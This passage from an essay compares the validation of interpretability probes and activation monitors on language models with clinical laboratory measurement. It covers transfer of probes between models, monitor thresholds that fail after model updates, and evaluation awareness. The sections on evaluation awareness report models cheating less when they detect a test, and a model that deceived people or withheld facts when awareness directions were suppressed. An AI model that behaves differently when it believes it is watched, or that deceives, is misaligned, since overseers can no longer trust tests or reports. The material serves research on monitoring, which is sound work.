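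A more practical remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary this way, and it reconstructed GPT-2's activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. However, the method improves only repeatability, which laboratories treat as part of precision. It doesn't reduce bias, because a feature can recur every time and still have the wrong label.

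### One dictionary for several models

Two models' activations can differ in length, so features from separate dictionaries have no natural correspondence. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into weights on the shared features, and its own decoder, which turns the weights back into activations. In training, all four models processed the same text. Half the time, all four jointly determined which features were active. Otherwise, one randomly chosen model determined them for all four, so that the dictionary could also be used with each model alone.

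The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained separately. For each feature, Ognev and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens that activated it most strongly in each model. For the median feature, 31.5 of the 50 tokens (63%) appeared on all four lists.

Feature descriptions also carried over fairly well between models. The researchers took descriptions that clearly identified a feature in at least one model and tested them on all four. The average clarity score was 0.98 in the models where the description was clear and 0.85 across all four. A score for how well the feature responded to the described concept fell from 0.64 to 0.57. However, only about 17% of the features had a description that clear in any model, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

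Training rewards the models for using the same features, so some of the agreement is built in. Ognev and colleagues also froze a dictionary trained on three models and attached the fourth by fitting only a new encoder and decoder. When Gemma-3 was the fourth model, the median overlap was 32 of 50. This is better evidence, because a model that lacked the relevant information could hardly have fitted so well. It isn't fully independent, because the new encoder also learns from which features the other models use.

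Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, obtained a similar result by mapping several models' activations into a common space and training one dictionary there. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of their 32 most active features were the same. But the researchers had screened the candidate models and kept only those they could align with a reference model. The models they kept scored at least 90% on the screening test, and the rejected ones scored 5% or less. Their results therefore describe models already known to be compatible.

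### Moving a probe to another model

A probe trained on one model can't simply be reused on another. Its weights refer to positions in the first model's activations, and position 500 in one model doesn't correspond to position 500 in another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed no better than chance, even though the two models' activations have the same length.

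Their solution is to describe each text by its relation to other texts. They run a fixed set of *anchor* texts, usually 300, through every model. Each new text x then gets one coordinate per anchor a, which is the angle between their activations:

r(x, a) = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

Here g joins the activations from all layers into one list. The same 300 coordinates describe x in two models of any size, and a probe trained on one model can run on the other without labels from it.

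The table compares probes that Bakker and Louizos moved in this way with probes trained on the target model. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The last column gives the share of the above-chance score that remains after the move, (moved − 0.5) / (trained on target − 0.5).

| What the probe predicts | Trained on target | Moved from another model | Share kept |
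|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to exam questions (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Unsafe responses to real users' prompts (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |
| Unsafe responses to curated prompts (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| The correct answer to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
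| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct, on GPT-OSS-20B | about 0.785 | 0.524 | about 8% |

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained on that model worked well, but every probe from another model scored near chance on it. The maths probe failed the same way on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. In both cases the information was present, but the imported probe couldn't detect it. A team with no labelled examples from the new model would have had no obvious way to notice the failure. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they allowed only 10% false alarms, which is closer to how a monitor would run.

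The type of label helps explain when a probe trained on one model works on another. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested 30 source-and-target pairs drawn from six models. They ran 600 neutral sentences through both models in each pair, found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. On three tasks whose labels depended only on the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance score. For sycophancy, where the label was whether the target model changed its answer to agree with the user, the AUROC of the standard probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. The AUROC of a simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes, fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

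Differences in the models' own behaviour caused part of that drop. On one shared subset of prompts, the models often disagreed about when to give in (their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and this accounted for 98% of the simpler probe's loss. Over all 300 prompts, the disagreement accounted for 31% of the loss, and a change in the relevant direction accounted for the rest. Models can differ in whether they flatter the user, but whether a prompt asks for a weapon depends only on the prompt.

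Kim and colleagues also report a probe for sycophancy that reached an AUROC of 1.000 on a model new to their common space. But their positive examples came from the part of a test set in which a user asks whether the model is sure, and their negative examples came from a baseline part, so a probe could separate the two by wording alone. The two studies use the same word for different measurands. A team that took the 1.000 as evidence that flattery detectors carry over between models could deploy one that misses much of the flattery. This kind of mismatch counts against premise 4.

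Moving a finished probe to another model is often unnecessary. Alpman and Altun compared their moved probes with new ones trained on a few labelled examples from the target model. The new probes needed four labels or fewer to match the moved probe at recognising unsafe prompts, and 57 on a task about maths problems. They recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available. Labels for a property of the text can be reused, but labels for a behaviour have to come from observing the new model.

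### Causal roles

The same information can be present in two models but affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues scored features shared by four models on how well each feature tracked its input and how strongly it affected the output. Across pairs of models, the correlations were 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. One model's output scores therefore account for only about 23% of the variation in another's, so a large effect in one model is weak evidence of a large effect in another. A feature's roles in different models are still related, since amplifying the same feature pushed all four models towards the same concept.

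Kim and colleagues demonstrated the difference by taking an activation from halfway up one model, translating it through their common space and running it through a second model's upper layers. The next word matched the second model's usual choice 72% to 88% of the time. When Llama processed a prompt about which AI model it was and Qwen's upper layers completed the answer, the output was "I am Qwen". The translated activation carried the content of the prompt, and the receiving model determined how that content affected the output.

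Location also varies between models. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares how two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, handle 58 constructs in the programming language Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that all contained it but otherwise differed, and kept the neurons active on every prompt. Wilam then used a second set of prompts, in which the same keyword appeared outside its grammatical role, for example inside a comment, and removed the neurons that also responded to these prompts. The remaining neurons were specific to the construct.

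The constructs with many such neurons were broadly the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the neurons were most concentrated around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen, and in layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. A researcher who validated a patching experiment at Qwen's layer 18 and repeated it at the same layer in DeepSeek would miss the layers where these neurons are most concentrated. With only two models, the study can't show what causes the difference or how common it is.

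### Why many readings fit equally well

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* helps explain these results. Training selects a function that has small errors on the training data, but many different functions can do that equally well.

For a simple probe this is easy to see. The probe scores an activation x with a weighted sum, w·x. Suppose that v is a direction at right angles to every training activation, so that v·x = 0 for all of them. Then

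(w + v)·x = w·x + v·x = w·x

and the probes w and w + v give identical scores on all the training texts. With 300 texts and activations of length 4,096, there are at least 3,796 independent directions to choose v from. On new inputs, or on another model's activations after translation, v·x need not be zero and the two probes can disagree. Training methods usually prefer small weights, which narrows the choice, but directions in which the activations barely vary leave nearly as much freedom.

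Alpman and Altun observed a related trade-off on TruthfulQA. When they made a probe rely less on such low-variance directions, its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 on the source model but rose from 0.81 to 0.82 on other models. Choosing the best probe for model A can therefore mean choosing a worse one for model B. They also found that more flexible ways of aligning two models matched the neutral sentences better but transferred the probes less well, so a good general alignment doesn't guarantee that a particular reading is correct.

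Thermometers avoid this problem because different kinds agree. As temperature rises, mercury expands, a wire's electrical resistance increases, and a surface gives off more infrared light. Instruments based on these effects give the same temperature after calibration, which is good evidence that there is one quantity to measure. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* makes this kind of agreement a requirement, called *measurement stability*. If the same learning process produces m₁ and m₂, then m₁(o) ≈ m₂(o) must hold for every observation o.

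Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a failure of this requirement. In the paper's experiment, two models estimated air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. They had similar errors, calibration and noise tolerance, but the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

This is a single demonstration that used sensors selected for the purpose. A real thermometer could also have shown which model was more accurate at each temperature. Researchers have no equivalent instrument to settle such a disagreement about a property like deceptive intent.

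However, some uses do not need a stable quantity. According to the same paper, an unstable measure may still be good for prediction, ranking or supporting decisions. That would include a probe used only to select conversations for human review. A claim that the model *represents* deception needs more than an accurate probe, because a second, equally accurate probe might be measuring something else.

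### Hormones without an agreed standard

Glucose is one of the easier cases in clinical chemistry because it is a small molecule with a known structure, and a chemist can weigh it. Many hormones are harder cases because they are large proteins that circulate in several forms.

Anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH) is one of them. The ovaries produce it, and doctors use its level to estimate a woman's remaining supply of eggs and to plan fertility treatment. More than 14 manufacturers sell AMH tests, and most calibrate them against their own preparations, as Li, Robertson and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges in Measuring AMH in the Clinical Setting*.

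*Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* (Ferguson, Hockley and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which the World Health Organization (WHO) sent identical ampoules of the hormone to seven laboratories. Valid results from sixteen methods ranged from 282 to 1,157 nanograms per ampoule. The geometric coefficient of variation was 42%, so a typical result differed from the average by a factor of about 1.4.

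The laboratories also measured a second preparation with about half as much hormone. The method with the highest result for the first ampoule gave 1,157 and 554 nanograms, a ratio of 0.48. The method with the lowest gave 282 and 141, a ratio of 0.50. If a method multiplies every true value by some factor k, the factor cancels:

(k × second) / (k × first) = second / first

The spread fell from 42% to 12% when the second preparation was expressed relative to the first, so most of the disagreement was about the size of the unit. Ferguson and colleagues explain that the origin of the "nanogram of AMH" is unclear because nobody published how the first standards got their values. Manufacturers have since adjusted new tests to match the leading test's results on patients' samples, which makes the tests agree but doesn't establish what a nanogram is.

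A common ampoule only partly solves the problem. The WHO preparation did not behave like patients' samples (it was not commutable) in 7 of the 16 methods. The WHO approved it for investigating tests but not as a full international standard. Patients' blood also contains both a precursor, which cannot bind to the hormone's receptor, and a processed form, which can. The tests give a single combined value for the two forms, so two women with the same result may have different amounts of active hormone. AMH is similar in this way to a feature that researchers can read in two models but that has different effects in each.

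The main blood test for thyroid problems measures thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which has no accepted reference procedure either. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera*, measured samples from 29 patients with eight tests. The results of seven tests correlated with those of the eighth at 0.990 to 0.999, partly because the samples covered a thousandfold range of concentrations, but the slopes of the fitted lines ran from 0.801 to 1.299. By those lines, a patient with a TSH of 4.0 on the eighth test would get about 3.3 on one of the others and 5.3 on another. If doctors applied an upper limit of 4.5 to all the tests, they would consider the 3.3 normal and the 5.3 abnormal.

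The same thing can happen to a probe moved to another model. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the probe gives far too many false alarms at its old threshold.

Laboratories deal with this by keeping a separate normal range for each method. Sztefko and Szybowska (2012), in *Interpretation of Hormone Levels in Older Patients*, call such ranges mandatory and advise doctors not to have one patient's hormone measured by two laboratories that use different antibody tests. Clinical chemistry can therefore be useful even when instruments report different values for the same quantity.

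### A difference of degree or of kind?

The AMH ampoules suggest a way to compare the two fields. Readings that disagree may still measure the same quantity if a conversion makes them agree. For AMH, scaling by a ratio removed most of the disagreement.

For readable information, the difference is mostly one of degree. Rotations and anchor texts act as conversions, and for properties of a prompt they preserve nearly all of a probe's ability to rank cases. The remaining threshold problem is like the one with TSH, and the same remedy, setting a separate threshold for each model, should work. Probes may even have an advantage, because people can tell whether a prompt is harmful by reading it but can't tell a blood sample's AMH by looking at it.

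Behaviours such as sycophancy are harder to compare across models. Researchers can still use the same definition for every model and check a probe against whether the model changed its answer. They have no such check for hidden intentions in ordinary use, and a probe's high score on model A gives little reason to trust it on model B.

Dictionary entries differ in kind from hormones, at least when they don't recur from one dictionary to another, because a conversion can rescale a reading but can't supply a feature that the second dictionary lacks. Researchers can avoid this problem by agreeing to use a shared dictionary. That achieves what Sztefko and Szybowska call *harmonization*, in which methods agree because they use the same calibrator, but not full standardization. A shared dictionary is useful for reusing labels and comparing models, but the agreement doesn't show that the dictionary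 describes what any of the models is doing.

The difference between patients and models in causal roles is also closer to one of kind than of degree. TSH stimulates the thyroid in nearly every patient because patients share a biology. Separately trained models share much of their training data and some of their design, but the evidence so far shows only partial agreement in how they use information.

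*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. If so, the gap should narrow. Some of the probe results fit this. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for exam answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, and it scored 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

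The maths probe's failure on GPT-OSS-20B is evidence against a general rule. Even if two models had similar representations, they might not use them in the same way, as the experiment with Llama and Qwen showed. Most of the models in these studies are also far smaller than those leading developers deploy. Until there is better evidence, a causal finding in one model can suggest what to test in another, but researchers have to run that test before anyone relies on the finding there.

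## Does a validated tool stay valid when the model changes?

Premise 5 of the argument assumes that a validation's results still hold for later networks, and two kinds of change could undermine that. An *update* can move an existing signal, so that a probe reads from slightly the wrong place or uses a threshold that no longer fits. *Growth* can create or alter what people want to measure, as when a more capable model starts to recognise tests that earlier models treated as real work.

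One release can involve both an update and growth. The old test cases still have correct answers after an update, so a team can run them again, but after growth they may contain no example of what now matters.

### Frozen probes after an update

The most common updates are quantization and fine-tuning. *Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer digits, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run and should behave much the same. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples, often with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and trains only those.

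Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the same models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan tested 12 updates at six layers, with five versions of each probe, and completed 2,520 test cells. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

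| Update | Cells | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights by more careful methods | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, with the new weights merged into the old | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit quantized model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

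Merging the new weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the training, not from how the developer serves the model. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. The cells come from only 84 combinations of model, probe type and update, and the layers and probe versions within a combination tend to fail together.

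Some probes were much more fragile than others. Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for refusals. Refusal probes were the least fragile even though some of the fine-tuning trained refusals directly, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that detects it.

Part of this spread comes from the AUROC scale. Suppose that benign and harmful scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

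AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives. The refusal probes started at a median of 0.993. To lose 0.05, they would have to go from a d of about 3.5 to 2.2. The personal-information probes started at 0.848 and only had to go from 1.45 to 1.18. A fixed limit on the drop in AUROC is therefore much stricter for a mediocre probe than for a good one.

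Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without erasing it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, the median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining was usually unnecessary, though. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, much as Alpman and Altun did between different models, and ran the frozen probe on the result. In a separate set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this *realignment* repaired all of them. Maps fitted to wrongly paired prompts made performance worse, so the gain came from matching the two models.

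A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the loss or brought AUROC above 0.70. These criteria are lenient, but the realigned probes for personal information did much better, with average AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Larger changes to a model can do less harm. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models (models before any chat training), then ran them unchanged on the developer's chat version of each and on a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 examples. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. A linear probe's score depends only on movement along its own weight vector, so a turn into other directions doesn't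 change the score.

The choice of layer and tokens may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Duan read a single token at six preset layers, while Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and picked the best layer for each probe. If this explanation is right, a well-designed probe also holds up better when the model changes.

### A threshold can fail while the ranking holds

A monitor needs to rank inputs well and to have a suitable threshold for flagging them, and a model update can make the threshold unsuitable even when the ranking stays good. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on 16 updates between publicly released models. They trained a probe to flag harmful prompts, set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign ones, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model.

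They repeated two updates on a second dataset, which made 18 tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the probes had gone stale.

The worst case was the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, which raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service that receives a million benign prompts a day would go from about 10,000 daily false alarms to about 151,000.

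A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution, and measure every score in standard deviations above the benign average. A threshold at 2.33 has 1% of benign prompts above it. If the update raises all benign scores by 1.3, the threshold is only 2.33 − 1.3 = 1.03 above the new average, and

1 − Φ(1.03) ≈ 15%

of benign prompts now exceed it. If harmful scores also rise by 1.3, every harmful prompt keeps its place relative to every benign one, and AUROC does not change at all.

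The calculation also predicts how many harmful prompts the probe catches. Its AUROC before the update was 0.917, which corresponds to a d of 1.96. At a threshold of 2.33, it should catch 36% of harmful prompts before the shift and 82% after. Shire and Kim measured 40% and 79%. So the update made this monitor more sensitive, but worse for the people whose harmless prompts it flagged.

The opposite failure, in which a monitor misses more harmful prompts, is more dangerous. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B's chat model, the monitor's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Operators would see fewer alarms and might take this as good news.

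Scores can also spread out. If the benign standard deviation grows by 30% and the average stays the same, the threshold is 2.33 / 1.3 = 1.79 of the new standard deviations above the average, and false positives rise to 3.7%. Shire and Kim compared estimates based on the average and the spread with the measured change in 63 tests across nine updates. The estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change 90% of the time, compared with 73% for estimates based on the average alone. Many of those tests showed little change, which made them easy to get right. Among the 22 that did change, the figures were 77% using both and 41% using the average alone.

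It is less clear which updates cause the problems. Eight of the ten doublings came in the first nine tests, which all started from base models. The other nine tests mostly involved later revisions of chat models, and only three of those tests failed. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

### Detecting and repairing the fault

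A team can find most of these failures by keeping the benign prompts used to set the threshold and running them through the updated model. Shire and Kim tried several such checks on 156 combinations of update and layer and counted a threshold as damaged if its false-positive rate doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged thresholds detected | Undamaged thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Count the stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
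| Estimate the rate from the average and spread of their scores | 92% | 90% |
| General statistical test for any change in their scores | 97% | 54% |
| Look for a large drop in AUROC | 2% | 100% |

The repair is equally simple, since the team only has to move the threshold to where 1% of the stored prompts' new scores exceed it. In all nine tests of the first group, this brought the false-positive rate, averaged over many random splits of the data, to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single attempt is less exact. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so random sampling alone will typically put the rate off by about a third of its target (1/√10). With 5,000 prompts, the error is about 14%.

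Moving the threshold does not restore lost detection. After the worst Mistral update, the repaired monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% originally. A team can discover this loss only by also testing the monitor on labelled harmful prompts.

Realignment is less dependable here than Duan's results suggest, because a probe that passes Duan's criterion for repair can still flag far too many people. Shire and Kim applied realignment to their own updates and to nine fine-tuned models, 27 tests in all, and kept the old threshold. The ranking stayed good in every test, but with one common type of map the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a stricter map that only rotates the activations, it was off by that much in 13.

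The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the false-positive rate for the same probe and threshold rose by a factor of only 1.17 on ordinary benign prompts, but by 2.18 on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A team that stored only everyday prompts would have missed this second increase. Tsatsos found a similar weakness in probes that, at their default threshold, flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

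### How laboratories handle a change

Clinical laboratories face a small version of this problem each time a new lot of reagent arrives. Before using it, staff usually measure a set of patients' samples with both the old lot and the new one. Suppose they compare 20 samples using a glucose method with a coefficient of variation of 2%. The difference between two measurements of one sample has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8%. The standard deviation of the average of 20 such differences is 2.8 / √20 ≈ 0.6%, so a 4% shift between the lots would be unmistakable.

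Staff prefer patients' samples for this because control material is not always commutable, meaning that it does not always respond to a change as patients' samples do. The everyday prompts in the Phi test had the same weakness, since their results hardly changed while those for the alarming but harmless prompts did.

How much of a validation a laboratory repeats depends on what has changed. The ICH guideline on drug assays calls this *partial validation*, which can range from a single accuracy and precision run to nearly all the original experiments. The results on probes suggest a similar scale. Quantization is like a new reagent lot, and a quick comparison on stored prompts should be enough. Fine-tuning is more like replacing a critical part of the analyser, and the probe then needs a new threshold, a test on labelled harmful prompts and perhaps retraining. A successor model trained from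 scratch is like a new instrument, and probes moved between unrelated models can fail completely.

Duan also trained a statistical model to predict which probes would degrade, using only information from before the update. For a type of update that was not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. It did little better than the averages when the probed model was not in its training data. The predictions could help a team with hundreds of probes choose which to re-check first, but they can't replace the re-check.

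Model developers have some advantages over laboratories. Reagents can deteriorate without anyone noticing, but a developer knows when a model has changed and can test the new version before release. Developers can also reuse the same prompts indefinitely, whereas a laboratory eventually uses up a patient's plasma.

Stored prompts can spoil differently, by leaking into training data. Shire and Kim filtered one of their fine-tuning sets to remove every example whose prompt exactly matched a test prompt, but they still found test items elsewhere in the remaining conversations. A model may treat a prompt differently after training on it, so some of the stored prompts should stay private.

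Model updates therefore don't defeat premise 5. They can push a probe's errors far beyond any reasonable limit, but a check on stored prompts catches most of these failures before anyone relies on the new version. The premise only needs to add that a validation applies to a probe and a model version together. If either changes, the team has to repeat at least part of the validation.

### Evaluation awareness

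All of this depends on "harmful prompt" meaning the same thing before and after the update. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, has been less stable. It had already distorted Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic reports on evaluation awareness in *system cards*, the documents that accompany its major models. Its approach has changed a good deal in about a year. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 show two later stages. cheema (2026) quotes and criticises the most recent card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

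| Model | What counted as awareness | How Anthropic measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Remarks by the model that it might be in a test | Reading its output in three families of extreme scenarios | Many clear examples in all three |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Such remarks, and activations along three directions linked to testing | Comparing simulated audits with employees' real coding sessions | About 30% of the most realistic audits scored no higher than the median real session |
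| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | The same, and the model's own rating of how artificial a session seemed | Grading transcripts, running probes, and asking the model afterwards | Remarks in about 6% of audit transcripts; probes and ratings disagreed |
| Mythos 5.2 (late 2026) | Treating the situation as a test in a way that shapes a choice | Scoring each transcript from 1 to 10 on evidence from interpretability tools | 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher |

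Anthropic withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because it assumed, without measuring it, that the model would recognise the scenarios even when its output didn't say so. A month later, Anthropic listed evaluation awareness among the subjects of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5.

For Opus 4.8, researchers measured activations along three directions, one of which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. They had used the same method on Opus 4.7, but Anthropic warned that exact figures for the two models were not comparable because its simulated audits, which correspond to a chemist's samples, had changed in the meantime.

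The Opus 4.8 card also introduced a new target, *grader awareness*, or reasoning about how someone will score an answer. A second network translated activations from the model's training into short descriptions, and a classifier searched these for signs of such reasoning. It found signs in about 5% of the sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Anthropic does not yet trust this method to give precise rates. By September the new target had become more prominent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on written grader awareness but no section with "evaluation awareness" in its title.

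Two methods meant to measure how much a session looks like a test gave conflicting answers for Sonnet 5. Probes could not distinguish audits built from real coding sessions from the sessions themselves, but the model's own ratings could. When the audits instead used invented scenarios in a working coding environment, the probes could distinguish them from real sessions but the ratings could not. Anthropic traced the conflict to the real sessions used for comparison. Those that Sonnet 5 had not written itself scored as more test-like on the probes and less test-like in the ratings, so the two methods may be measuring different things.

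The 6% for Sonnet 5 counts written remarks, while the 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts internal signs that a judge connected to a choice, so the two figures don't form a trend. The Mythos 5.2 card also gives lower scores for earlier models on its own scale: 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This is better evidence that awareness has grown, but it depends on the interpretability tools working equally well on all four models. A tool that worked better on the newest model would produce the same pattern. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

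A small experiment suggests that the effect on behaviour may itself be new. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by peralice, describes giving models a coding task that invites cheating, with or without a line saying that the environment belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and chose the added line because it seemed the most revealing of several. If the result holds up, a probe could detect "this is a test" perfectly in both models, even though what it detects has little effect on cheating in Fable 5.1 and a large effect in Fable 5.2.

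Anthropic has tried to measure this effect directly by suppressing the three directions in Opus 4.8 during 200 audit scenarios. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, as it had in earlier models, but the type of misbehaviour changed. Earlier models had mostly complied with requests they would normally refuse, whereas Opus 4.8 more often deceived people or left out important facts.

Interference is a problem here, as it was in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Suppressing directions from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misbehaviour, though by less. Suppressing any direction made the model's output worse.

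### Larger dictionaries split features

With sparse autoencoders, the target can also change even when the model stays the same. Developers often train larger dictionaries, hoping to find rarer concepts. In a larger dictionary, a feature such as "legal text" may split into several narrower ones, for contracts, statutes and court rulings. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain how a dictionary could end up with too many entries for one feature. They trained small dictionaries on points around a circle. Each entry covered a wide arc when there were four and a narrow arc when there were 24. Reconstruction kept improving slightly as they added entries, so training favored using more of them on the same circle.

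They then modelled a whole dictionary. Suppose that the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a feature covered by n entries shrinks as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of different features that N entries find grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature could absorb entries this way, and a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

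Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra entries soon stopped helping. So the extreme case may be rare, but even mild splitting is a problem for a validated feature.

Suppose a team has validated one entry as a detector that catches 90% of cases, and a larger dictionary splits those cases equally among ten entries. Each would catch about 9%. The team can combine the ten, but their false alarms may add up. If each wrongly fires on 0.2% of benign texts, the combination could flag up to 2%. So the team needs to decide which entries belong in the combination and then validate it afresh. The first step is a judgment about what the old label meant, which the team can't settle with new test data.

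### When the target is new

In laboratory medicine, too, what a test measures can change after the test is validated. In late 2020, the Alpha variant of the coronavirus carried a mutation that made one of the three gene targets in a widely used PCR test come back negative. Laboratories could still detect the virus from the other two, and some used the missing signal to track the variant's spread. They knew what the negative result meant because they could sequence the virus and see the mutation.

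Researchers have several ways to measure evaluation awareness, but no equivalent of sequencing. Auditors know which transcripts came from tests, so they can check, for every new model, whether a probe separates tests from real use. But they have no independent way to determine whether the model recognised a given test. To learn whether recognition changed the model's behaviour, they have to intervene by rewording the prompt or suppressing a direction in the model's activations.

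Repeating the old check can even be misleading. A team might validate a probe on Fable 5.1 by testing whether it picks out transcripts in which the model remarks on being in a test. The same probe might pass again on Fable 5.2 with the same kind of transcripts. Passing would not show whether the probe identifies the cases where awareness of being tested stops the model from cheating, since transcripts from Fable 5.1 would contain few or no such cases. Repeating peralice's prompt experiment would reveal the change, but only to a team that already suspected that awareness might affect cheating.

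Before re-checking a tool on a new model, a team has to decide whether the old labels still describe what it wants to detect. For harmful prompts they usually will, and the laboratory's routine of comparing, adjusting and retesting works well. If the labels no longer fit, the team has to write a new definition and collect new cases that fit it. The error rates from the earlier validation apply to the old definition, so nobody should quote them for the new one.

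## What if the people who evaluate a tool also adapt it?

A hospital that buys a glucose kit follows the manufacturer's instructions, so it runs the procedure the manufacturer tested. Interpretability researchers rarely have such instructions. They set up a tool again for each model and question, and often the same people then report how well it worked. This is a problem for premise 6, which assumes that people keep using the procedure they validated.

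### The settings behind a reading

An analyst has to make several choices before a tool gives any reading.

| Setting | What the analyst decides | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Where in the network to read or intervene | The network may not have computed the information yet, or may already have settled its answer |
| Token position | Which tokens' activations to use | The last token before the answer can carry different information from the tokens of the request |
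| Dataset | Which examples count as positive and negative | The tool may respond to some other difference between the two groups, such as wording |
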